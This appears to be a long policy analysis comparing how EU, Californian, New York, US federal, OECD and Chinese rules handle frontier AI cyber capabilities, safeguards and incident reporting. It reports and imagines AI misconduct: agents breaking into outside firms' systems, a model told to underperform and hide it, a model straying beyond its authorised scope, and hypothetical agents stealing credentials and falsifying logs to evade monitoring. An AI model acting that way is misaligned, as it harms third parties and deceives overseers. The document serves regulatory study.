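On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model still in development. It had reached that conclusion the night before. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes stricter isolation of test environments, tighter limits on network access, and monitoring of Astra wherever it acted as an agent. OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new controls.

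Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful behaviour) on the latest models intended for release. OpenAI paused both because of Astra's test results and because its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. The largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating. The company released Astra to the public on 3 September, but opened its advanced cyber functions only to vetted users, in phases.

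OpenAI therefore had to decide within a month whether its safeguards were good enough. Astra refused 91.5% of requests written to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relied on separate classifiers and account checks to catch the requests Astra did not refuse. Four outside firms found no bypass that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's own automated searches did find some techniques for getting help with exploits, and the company then mitigated those techniques.

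Astra's willingness to produce exploits also depended on the user's level of access. With ordinary safeguards, it completed 2.4% of requests for exploits that demonstrate a flaw, compared with 92% for vetted defenders in OpenAI's Daybreak Blue programme. The Critical rating describes the underlying model, but most customers got a version much less useful to an attacker.

Protection against unauthorised actions by the model itself was harder to assess. AISI had little time and did not directly test whether Astra could evade monitoring, but it found that the model had abilities that could help it do so. OpenAI's leaders decided that the safeguards were sufficient. The framework's test is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and there is no published numerical threshold for this.

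Which of these steps the law required depends partly on which of OpenAI's two policies contains them. The company's official framework under SB 53 is the Governance Framework, not the older Preparedness Framework. The Governance Framework bars release while the remaining risk is unacceptable. But the explicit rule that a Critical model needs safeguards during development is in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) describes as including practices beyond current legal requirements. Because the two documents refer to each other, the Attorney General could argue that the stricter rule is also binding, but that would not be easy.

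The table below shows whether each source required the step, assuming that Astra's training compute exceeded both legal thresholds, which is very likely, and that OpenAI offered the model in the EU.

| Step | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | EU rules | California's SB 53 | UK law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing cyber ability before release | Yes | Yes | Yes, through the Governance Framework | No |
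| Tighter controls during development | Yes at Critical; a precaution before 1 September | Yes, if the risk was otherwise unacceptable | Doubtful | No |
| Two-week training pause | No | No, unless nothing else made the risk acceptable | No | No |
| Announcements of 7 August and 1 September | No | No | No | No |
| Adequate safeguards before release | Yes | Yes | Yes, through the Governance Framework | No |
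| Limiting advanced cyber functions to vetted users | No, one safeguard among several | No, one safeguard among several | No, one safeguard among several | No |
| Reporting test results at release | Yes, to the public | Yes, to the AI Office | Yes, a public summary | No |
| Testing by AISI | No | No, though the Code calls for some independent testing | No | No |

The public warnings, which gave outsiders several weeks' notice, were thus entirely voluntary. SB 53 does not require a developer to publish a summary of its risk assessments until it releases the model. Before then, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of catastrophic risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months, but it need not publish them. No UK statute sets risk thresholds for frontier models or requires a developer to act on a test result, and AISI tested Astra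 because OpenAI agreed.

A capability threshold can also fail to cover the reason for holding a model back. Reuters reported that in September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. That finding concerns propensity, so a company whose tiers covered only capability would have needed another rule to act on it.

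### When a developer rewrites its own rules

SB 53 obliges a large developer to follow a framework that it writes itself. One objection is that the developer can therefore reduce its legal obligations by weakening the framework.

Anthropic's revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect from 24 February 2026, looks like a good test of this. METR had counted Anthropic among eight companies whose policies set conditions for halting development. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the revision dropped the pledge to pause if safeguards were inadequate, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A serious argument for such a change is that a careful developer that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But SB 53 had taken effect less than two months earlier and did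 not prevent the change.

The case doesn't fit the objection neatly, however, because the abandoned pledge was probably never one that California could enforce directly. In December 2025 Anthropic had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. OpenAI made a similar division between its two frameworks five months later. This points to a more serious weakness than the one in the objection, since a developer has no need to weaken its enforceable framework if it puts its most demanding promises in another document.

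SB 53 limits what a company can do with its enforceable framework. The framework must cover, among other topics, how the developer sets thresholds, applies safeguards and reviews them before release, so a company cannot comply by deleting its thresholds. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The statute also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, which could apply to claims in a company's voluntary policy.

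The 30-day deadline allows a developer to release a model before explaining why it relaxed its framework. For example, it could relax the framework on 1 March, release a model under the relaxed version on 10 March and publish its reasons on 31 March, three weeks after the release. SB 53 also does not let officials reject a justification because it is weak. It does create a public record of the change, which customers, journalists and legislators can use against the company.

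This is less of a problem under European law, because the AI Act's duty to mitigate systemic risk does not change when a company edits its framework. A provider that relaxes its tiers still has to persuade the AI Office that the remaining risk is acceptable.

### The American restriction on foreign access

The US government has also restricted access to frontier models directly. In June 2026 it barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's most advanced models, as Computer Weekly reported. Nationality plays no part in the company thresholds compared above. OpenAI later voluntarily limited access to Astra's advanced cyber functions in what it called high-risk jurisdictions.

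The restriction is odd given that the executive order of 2 June created no permit requirement. A developer can apparently be free to release a model and still lose customers in most of the world. But a brief account in a trade publication is weak evidence of the restriction's legal basis or exact terms, so it does not establish that American law imposes any general duty on developers after a dangerous test result.

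## Which incidents must be reported, to whom and how fast

Even a well-tested model with strong safeguards can injure someone or break into another company's network. Each law sets its own trigger for when the developer must report such an incident to an authority. The EU, California and New York all require a report in the worst cases, such as a death caused by a model that has escaped its developer's control. EU law and the two state laws can differ on whether a report is required when a model does something alarming but physically hurts nobody, as in the agent breaches of 2026.

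### The EU's definition of a serious incident

Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to keep track of serious incidents, document them, and report them "without undue delay", together with possible corrective measures. The reports go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to at least one of the following:

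- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that this definition mainly covers harm that has already happened and leaves out near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. Some of its wording is also quite restrictive. If a model's error cuts off a city's water for an afternoon and engineers fully restore the supply, the disruption may not count because it may be serious without being irreversible. But the phrase "directly or indirectly" broadens the definition. If a model recommends the wrong dose of a drug, a nurse relies on it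 and the patient dies, the death counts even though a human gave the drug.

The item on fundamental rights extends furthest beyond physical harm. Protection of personal data is a fundamental right in the EU, so a model that leaked thousands of medical records could cause a serious incident without injuring anyone or damaging property.

The definition refers to AI systems, the products that companies build around models, but Article 55 binds the providers of the models. A provider may therefore have to report something that happened in another company's product, and may learn of it later than others do. Sidhu and colleagues note that the signs of an incident are often scattered among cloud providers, partner companies and developers who build on the model. Companies that sign the Code of Practice agree to consult sources such as press reports and incident databases, and to make it easier for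 customers and other outsiders to report incidents to them.

The Act sets no number of days for reports about models. Its better-known deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days are in Article 73, which covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Commitment 9 of the Code adapts those deadlines for models and adds another. A signatory has:

- 2 days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
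- 5 days to report a serious cybersecurity breach;
- 10 days to report a death;
- 15 days to report serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights law.

The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. A reasonably likely causal link between the model and the harm is enough, even without proof.

The five-day category expressly includes cyberattacks and the copying of a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), whether by a thief or by the model itself. The Act does not mention cybersecurity in its list of four harms, so it is unclear whether a signatory must report a cyberattack that causes none of those harms.

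On a broad reading, the Code places serious cybersecurity breaches alongside deaths because both count as serious incidents. On a narrow reading, Commitment 9 only explains how to carry out Article 55, and a voluntary code can't add a fifth harm to the four in the legal definition. The five-day deadline would then apply only to a breach that also caused one of those four, such as serious harm to property. The broad reading fits the Code's wording better, because copying a model's weights often causes none of the four harms immediately, and explicitly mentioning it would otherwise achieve little. The narrow reading is stronger for a company that has not signed the Code.

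### California's four categories

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers of any size to report a "critical safety incident". As quoted by Sidhu and colleagues, the statute covers four kinds of event:

1. somebody without authorisation gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and a person dies or is physically injured as a result;
2. a catastrophic risk, as the statute defines it, comes about and causes harm;
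3. a loss of control over a frontier model kills or physically injures someone;
4. a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The EU's definition covers some incidents that SB 53's does not, and the reverse may also be true. Suppose that an agent acting alone attacks a factory, destroys $900 million of equipment and injures nobody. The damage is clearly serious harm to property under the AI Act, but it falls below SB 53's $1 billion threshold for catastrophic risk, and none of SB 53's other categories applies unless the agent also deceived its developer. Now suppose that a developer loses control of an agent, which interferes with a warehouse robot, and the robot breaks a worker's finger.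 SB 53 requires a report because any bodily injury is enough. The EU might not, because a broken finger may not be "serious" harm to health.

The Legislature's amendments limited some categories of reportable incident to those causing actual harm. In the final text, the categories for stolen weights and loss of control both require death or bodily injury. A developer that discovers the theft of a frontier model's weights therefore has nothing to report under the stolen-weights category until somebody is hurt, which could happen months later and in a country where nobody connects the injury with the theft. Without the limit, the developer would have to report the theft within 15 days of discovering it.

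The narrower definition is reasonable. An injury is relatively easy to recognise, and the state's emergency office has more time for each case if it doesn't receive a report every time an agent opens a forbidden file. However, the office may not hear of a theft until it's too late to help contain it.

Deception is the one category that requires no harm. Sidhu and colleagues observe that such a clause determines whether a developer must report anything before harm occurs. But the model must deceive its own developer, so an agent that tricks an employee of another company does not qualify on that ground alone. The deception must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. SB 53 has no test for how much of an increase is material, and the developer makes the first judgement about its own model.

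The exception for evaluations refers to an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception that subverts controls. It clearly covers OpenAI's trial in which the company told Astra to underperform and hide it, because the purpose was to produce deception. It would probably not apply if an agent falsified its activity logs during an exercise on a cyber range, because the range is meant to measure hacking. A developer might reply that it designs adversarial tests to bring out misconduct of every kind, but the statute's wording is specific to deception.

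### New York's shorter deadline

New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident. An earlier version set a much higher bar by tying safety incidents to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or $1 billion in damage, according to Sidhu and colleagues. Governor Hochul signed the final text on 27 March 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), which cites the law firm Wiley.

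The RAISE Act covers frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts universities' academic research, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. Few major commercial models are likely to fall outside the law on geographical grounds.

The main difference is the deadline, which is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. New York's 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. A developer therefore can't postpone New York's deadline by leaving its internal investigation open.

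Suppose a developer notices suspicious gaps in an agent's logs on 1 March 2027. On 10 March it confirms that the agent falsified the logs to escape monitoring, in a way that meets every condition of the deception category. If the gaps already supported a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, New York's deadline was 4 March. In California, the developer could argue that it discovered the incident only on 10 March and so has until 25 March.

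New York had most of the system for administering its law in place by December 2026. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new body within the state's Department of Financial Services, opened its online portal on 10 November. Large developers must register there by 1 January 2027, the day the law takes effect. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* says the public will also be able to report suspected incidents, and DIGIT will publish an annual summary of the reports it receives.

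The department can also make binding rules. By December it had apparently not adopted any on incident reporting, and the practical details came from guidance. DIGIT's website repeats the "reasonable belief" test, according to Infobae. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* attributes the quarterly deadlines for summaries of internal risk assessments to current departmental guidance. The department could change such guidance more easily than the 72-hour deadline, which is in the statute.

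Developers will soon face different obligations in more than two states. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, has similar requirements and adds independent audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

### Hazards, near misses and control incidents

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries that agree on common policy standards, uses separate terms for events that cause harm and events that could. An AI *incident* is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. An AI *hazard* is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

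The OECD's list of harms resembles the AI Act's but is broader. Disruption need not be serious or irreversible, and the protected rights include labour and intellectual property rights. An agent that wrongly shut down a railway's ticketing system for an hour might cause an incident under the OECD's definition but not a serious incident under EU law. If engineers stopped the agent a minute before the shutdown, the OECD's term for the event would be a hazard. The OECD's definitions create no duty to report, but they give governments and researchers common terms for collecting cases.

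The October 2026 guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA doesn't require harm either. Its main term is "control incident", which, according to the National Law Review, means that one or more agents take significant, uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator uses to limit the task or keep humans in charge. The operator's rules can be explicit or implicit, so an action can qualify even if the developer didn't foresee and forbid that exact action.

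A "control near-miss" is an event that did not become a control incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If an agent copies a stolen password and a monitor stops it before it logs in, the copying may already be a control incident. If the monitor stops the agent while it is still trying to open the password file, the event is more likely to be a near-miss.

US federal law already defines a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target, whereas in a control incident the AI is the source of the problem. The two overlap if an agent breaks into another company's network, but a control incident need not involve hacking. The agencies' examples include an AI making financial transactions, messaging outsiders or manipulating physical machinery without authorisation.

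"Uninstructed" is the most contestable word. An action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. The definition therefore excludes actions caused by prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in a web page or other material the agent reads. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga calls this exclusion a blind spot. A company whose files an agent has stolen has little reason to care whether the agent was obeying a hidden command.

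The exclusion makes some sense for a developer trying to prevent a repeat. An agent that steals because an attacker tricked it needs better protection against malicious inputs, while one that steals to finish its task may need different training. But it may not be clear which happened until investigators have read the logs. The AI Act's definition avoids this problem because it depends on the resulting harm, regardless of who gave the instruction.

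The guidance asks developers to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including third parties that were not the final target, and to share timelines and transcripts with their security teams. Article 55 of the AI Act and SB 53's reporting section, both binding, don't require developers to tell victims. TechRadar's contributor is right that the guidance doesn't address victims, who may need advice on detecting an agent that nobody has warned them about.

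According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, developers should first meet their legal obligations and then voluntarily share information about control incidents and near misses with CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. The agencies especially want to know what unsanctioned actions the agent took, what explains them, and which computers it reached.

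NIST may add the same distinction to its general guide to incident response, which many organisations already use for cyberattacks. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and another on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

### What a report contains and who can read it

The table below compares the reporting procedures once an event qualifies. The EU column describes the commitments of companies that have signed the Code.

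| | EU | California | New York | US federal guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First report | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours | Voluntary, no fixed deadline |
| Start of the period | Awareness of the model's involvement | Discovery of the incident | Determination that an incident occurred, or facts supporting a reasonable belief | None |
| Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | No separate deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours, plus the 72-hour report | No separate deadline |
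| Recipient | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority, such as the police, for 24-hour notices | DIGIT; an appropriate authority, such as the police, for 24-hour notices | CAISSI and the NSA |
| Contents | Dates, harm, victims, chain of events, model, evidence of its involvement, response, recommendations | Date, why the event qualifies, a short plain statement, whether it involved internal use | The same four items as California | Unsanctioned actions and the explanation for them |
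| Follow-up | Updates at least every four weeks until resolved; final report within 60 days after that | Optional amended report | Set by state guidance or rules, if at all | After-action report by the developer |
| Publicity | Confidential under the AI Act | Exempt from public records law; anonymised annual report | Exempt from public records law; annual public summary | Public disclosure where appropriate |

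The EU asks for much more information than the American states do. Under the statutory text reproduced by the legal research site CounselStack, a California report could be a few sentences long. A signatory of the European Code must eventually provide a root cause analysis, which covers the outputs that led to the incident, the inputs behind them and any safeguards that failed. The signatory must also describe related patterns, including relevant data on near misses. A near miss that did not have to be reported when it happened can therefore appear in the report on a later incident.

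A developer facing a two-day EU deadline will often not yet know what caused the incident, so the Code leaves the root cause analysis out of the first report. California law gives developers more time to investigate, 15 days, but lets them decide whether to file an amended report when they learn more.

The European Commission has published a template for reporting serious incidents involving models with systemic risk. It covers broadly the same information as Commitment 9 and states that submitting a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. A company must report when it reasonably suspects that its model was involved, before it knows whether anyone was at fault, so without this assurance a cautious lawyer might advise waiting for certainty. The AI Office could still start asking questions because of the facts in a report, and nothing in the statement suggests that it may not use those facts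 in a later investigation. SB 53's reporting section contains no similar assurance.

California and New York keep the reports confidential. New York exempts them from its public records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Confidentiality is useful because a detailed account of how an agent escaped could help an attacker or reveal a weakness that the victim has not yet fixed. But it also leaves outsiders dependent on official summaries. California's first annual report is due in 2027 and must be anonymised, so readers may learn how many incidents there were but not whether one company was responsible for all of them.

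California's Attorney General and Office of Emergency Services may still share confidential reports with the Legislature, the Governor, federal agencies or other state agencies, after strongly considering risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. New York's officials have broader discretion over sharing, according to Gluck, who says they may consider factors including the severity of the incident and the need to coordinate with other bodies.

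All binding deadlines start when the developer learns of an incident, so poor monitoring can delay a report without breaching the deadline. TechRadar reports that a false tip one of Anthropic's models sent to the police went undetected for 72 days. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October 2026 that companies relied almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models in testing environments. Automated monitors also miss incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

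SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring a large developer's safety framework to cover how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, but the law does not require a particular kind of monitoring. A company that followed a weak monitoring plan might therefore comply with its framework and still discover an incident late.

### An agent steals credentials

Suppose a large developer has signed the Code of Practice and sells a frontier model in Europe and the United States. In March 2027 the developer gives an agent an ordinary programming task. The agent can't reach a database it needs, so without being told to, it breaks into a poorly protected server at an outside accounting firm, copies three employees' login credentials and uses them to read some files. Nobody is hurt. The developer learns of the theft on day 0.

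| Source of the definition | Is a report due? | Words that decide |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Probably, by day 5 | "Serious cybersecurity breach" |
| California's SB 53 | No | "Death or bodily injury" |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | "Death or bodily injury" |
| US federal guidance | Only a voluntary one, with no deadline | "Significant uninstructed actions" |
| OECD definitions | No, though the event is at least a hazard | "Could plausibly lead to" |
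| UK law on frontier models | No | No statute applies |

The developer probably has to report this breach in the EU, but that depends on whether the broad reading of the Code is right and whether the breach is serious. Stealing three passwords might not seem serious if the firm cancels them within minutes, but it seems more serious if they give access to the tax records of 10,000 clients. In that case, the developer might also have to report under the fundamental-rights item by day 15. If the narrow reading is right and the files contained no personal data, the developer may not have to report anything to the AI Office.

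If the developer reports on day 5, its first update is due by day 33. If it resolves the incident on day 40, the final report is due by day 100.

The event could become reportable in the American states if the agent had also falsified the developer's own logs to hide the theft. The exception for evaluations designed to elicit deception wouldn't apply, because the agent was doing a programming task. If the falsification demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk, the report would be due in New York by day 3 and in California by day 15. One lie about three passwords may not demonstrate that, but a method that could defeat all of the developer's monitoring would be much stronger evidence.

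Suppose instead that the logs are accurate, but the stolen credentials unlock the controls of hospital ventilators. SB 53's 24-hour rule applies when "a critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk, and the definition of such an incident mostly requires that harm has already occurred. If nobody has yet been injured and the agent has not deceived its developer, there may be no critical safety incident, so on a literal reading the developer has no duty to warn anyone, even though patients could die. A court might try to avoid such an odd result, and any sensible developer would call the hospital anyway.

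If a ventilator then fails and injures a patient, the case depends on the meaning of "loss of control", which SB 53 does not define. The developer could argue that it never lost control of the agent because it could have switched it off at any time. California could answer that a developer doesn't control an agent whose actions it neither ordered nor noticed.

The federal result would change if the agent had followed a command that a criminal hid on a web page. The theft would then not be a control incident. The other results in the table would stay the same, because none depends on who instructed the agent.

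It is also unclear how to count repeated events. If 40 copies of the agent rob 40 firms in one night, that could be one incident or 40. Sidhu and colleagues list this among the field's open problems. The European Code lets signatories combine similar incidents in one report if they meet the deadline for the first incident. SB 53's reporting section has no rule on this. The count could affect the size of a fine, since California's penalty of up to $1 million applies to each violation.

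### Overlap with cyber and data-breach rules

The accounting firm may have its own reporting duties. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation responsible for personal data must generally notify its data-protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The United Kingdom's version of the regulation sets the same deadline. These duties mostly fall on the organisation whose data or systems the agent reached, whereas the AI rules apply to the model's developer.

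US rules on cyber incidents vary by sector. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* describes a federal rule, still unfinished when the article appeared, that would require companies in critical infrastructure to report significant cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. Cleared defence contractors must already notify the Department of War within 72 hours. Companies listed on US stock exchanges must disclose a cyber incident to investors within four business days of determining that it is material. A Senate bill would also require the Pentagon's large AI suppliers to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA.

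One company can be subject to both sets of rules. If a thief steals a listed developer's model weights, the developer may have to tell its investors within days, even though SB 53 requires no report until the theft results in an injury. In the credentials example, the accounting firm may not know about the theft until the developer tells it, which neither SB 53 nor Article 55 requires the developer to do. In that case, the firm's 72 hours to report under the data-protection rules would start when it hears from the developer.

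## How far countries have adopted the same practices

The binding reporting duties described so far come from the EU and a few American states, and many countries have no equivalent. Three comparative studies, all with cut-off dates in the summer of 2026, measure how widely governments have adopted the same practices. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the texts of rules for frontier models. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) searched for individual provisions country by country. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) also looks for signs that the arrangements work in practice.

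| Study | Sample | Cut-off | Result on incident reporting | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | Nine laws, bills, codes and proposals | June 2026 | Many of the nine include it, with different deadlines | National rules outside the US and EU |
| Schwab and colleagues | 101 instruments in 20 jurisdictions | 30 July 2026 | Ten of 20 have no duty of their own | The US, China, defence |
| World Internet Conference | 24 countries | 31 August 2026 | Six of 24 have "relatively stable arrangements" | Military AI, general cyber and data rules |

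### Similar methods, different scope

CSIS compared six US state bills, the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, the commitments companies made in Seoul in 2024, and Anthropic's legislative proposal. It found that all nine call on developers to write a safety framework, publish at least a redacted version, assess the model's risks and take measures to reduce them. All but Anthropic's also call for security measures, such as protecting the model's weights from theft.

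Jurisdictions agree less on who checks the developer's work. Illinois requires independent evaluation, while New York and California require only disclosure. None of the newer state bills revives the shutdown requirement from California's vetoed SB 1047.

The texts differ most in what they govern. CSIS found differences in which companies have duties, which models and risks are covered, and how much harm makes a risk catastrophic. For example, a developer might find that its model could run a very persuasive political manipulation campaign. The Code treats large-scale manipulation as a systemic risk. The state bills cover weapons, cyberattacks, serious crimes committed with little human control and, in most cases, loss of control, and they set the threshold at more than 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The developer could document its work in the same kind of framework for the EU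 and California, but only the EU would require it to address this risk.

Only three of the nine similar texts, those from California, New York and Illinois, are enacted statutes. The texts also influenced one another. New York took its definition of a critical safety incident from California, and Anthropic wrote its proposal to inform legislators. CSIS observes that the modest bills, which matched what companies already did, became law, while the most demanding ones failed. The similarity is therefore good evidence that legislators and large developers settled on a common approach, but weaker evidence that many governments reached it independently.

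### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

Schwab and colleagues studied what they call AI middle powers, jurisdictions that matter as markets or rule-makers but host no company that has trained a model above California's threshold of 10^26 operations. They covered the EU and 19 countries, including the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, India, Brazil and Kenya. Five researchers searched official sources for provisions on four subjects: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. If a completed search found nothing on a subject, they recorded a "confirmed absence" to distinguish a missing rule from a country nobody had examined.

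Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions address at least three of the four subjects, but only 22% of the provisions are in binding law. Incident reporting is the subject on which the researchers most often found no rule. Of the 105 records on it in their database, 27 are provisions that impose or recommend some kind of reporting and 78 are confirmed absences.

The 78 absences are database records rather than countries, and the 27 provisions include recommendations and parts of bills that have not passed. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no provision of their own for reporting serious incidents caused by general-purpose AI. Eight of these are Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. The other two, France and Germany, are subject to EU law.

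Many existing provisions are incomplete. The researchers argue that an enforceable reporting duty needs a recipient, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence for not reporting. Only three of the 27 provisions state both a deadline and a consequence. Two are in the EU's AI Act, and the third is a Brazilian resolution on the use of generative AI in the courts. Article 55, the AI Act's rule for the most capable models, isn't one of the three because it requires reporting "without undue delay", which sets no fixed period. In this sample, no developer outside the EU is currently under a binding duty to report a serious AI incident.

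The study leaves out the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models, so its totals don't include California or New York. It also excludes general laws that don't specifically concern general-purpose AI. If an agent steals personal data in Switzerland, ordinary data-protection rules may still require the victim to notify somebody. But an agent that escapes its test environment without taking personal data or interrupting a service might not trigger any of these general laws.

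The figures are also provisional. The study is a working paper, the researchers used AI models to help extract much of the data, and they are still revising the database.

### Arrangements that work in practice

The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, reached a similar result by a different method. Researchers from Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance wrote its report, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University co-led the programme behind it. The 24 countries include the United States, China, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan and India. Thirteen are high-income, eight are upper-middle-income and three are poorer.

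For each country, the researchers answered 130 yes-or-no questions from public sources and used the answers to grade 22 indicators from S (best) to D. They treated a grade of S or A as a sign of "relatively stable arrangements". Six of the 24 countries reached that level for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, and seven did for exchanging risk information and holding exercises across borders. Many more reached it for preparatory work, with 16 doing so for setting and updating standards and 14 for taking part in international bodies. High-income countries did better overall, though countries with similar incomes had different strengths.

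To get an A for incident reporting, a country needs an official channel for AI incidents, a legal duty to report them and a published record, since 2024, of officials receiving or handling a specific case. Despite the indicator's name, a country can get an A without covering near misses, so developers could be sharing near misses in fewer than the six countries counted.

The same rules could also understate how much law exists. A country with a new reporting duty and no published cases gets at most a B, which penalises systems that keep reports confidential. The World Internet Conference cautions that not finding evidence of an arrangement doesn't prove that none exists. EU regulations also count separately for France, Germany and Italy, so up to three of the six countries could have a legal duty that comes from the same regulation.

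Sam Daws, an adviser to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is more optimistic. According to the World Internet Conference (2026), he said that legislation in the EU, the United States and China showed "a high degree of similarity" on testing, safe deployment and monitoring. The studies do not necessarily contradict him, because laws can cover the same subjects but impose very different duties, as China's example shows.

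### China

Unlike California and the US government, China already requires an official assessment of certain AI services before release. Under measures in force since August 2023, providers whose models could influence public opinion or mobilise people must register them with regulators and pass a security assessment (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). The assessment covers, among other things, whether the model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination and is adequately reliable, so a model that is very good at hacking could still pass.

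Chinese rules on incidents come closer to the concerns of Western regulators. In September 2025 a national standards committee, TC260, issued emergency response guidelines for generative AI services. The guidelines sort security incidents into ten categories and four severity levels, and cover AI-generated cyberattacks, tampering with models and hidden backdoors. They also recommend automated monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs, and set out steps for preparation, early warning, response and recovery.

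If the agent in the credentials example had stolen from a Chinese accounting firm, the theft would plausibly fit the category of AI-generated cyberattacks in China's non-binding guidelines, even though nobody was hurt. Its severity level would then reflect how serious it was. By contrast, most categories in California's SB 53 cover an event only if it causes harm.

Other Chinese documents have more official weight. The national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 added language on monitoring and assessing AI risks. Zhang and colleagues say that current regulations require incident reporting, but that measures to prevent catastrophes during research and development are still underdeveloped.

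China's frontier-risk frameworks are voluntary. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a framework for developers to adopt. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" to mark unacceptable risk. A model that approaches a yellow line should get stronger protections and more oversight, and one that crosses a red line may face limits on further development or release. The framework has detailed thresholds for cyber offence, biological threats and loss of control. The laboratory and Concordia released a second version in July 2026.

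Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, promised in December 2024 to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards with methods such as red teaming (adversarial testing). A July 2025 revision of these commitments also covered the misuse of AI in "frontier fields" and attracted five more signatories.

The companies' actual practices are harder to determine. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for cyber offence and self-replication, but it did not publish the results. A government-affiliated research institute published an evaluation of fifteen code-writing models and rated two as high risk. One of the institute's concerns was how often people without professional skills could get complete attack code, and much the same concern underlies several Western companies' cyber thresholds.

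Zhang and colleagues see a global convergence on safety frameworks and want Chinese regulators to make them mandatory. The Shanghai framework does resemble the Western ones, though a sceptical reader might discount their account of convergence somewhat because it supports their recommendation. The frameworks differ in legal force. In California, a large developer that breaks its published framework can face a civil penalty, while the Shanghai framework is a template that Chinese developers may choose to use.

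### South Korea, Japan, India and the United Kingdom

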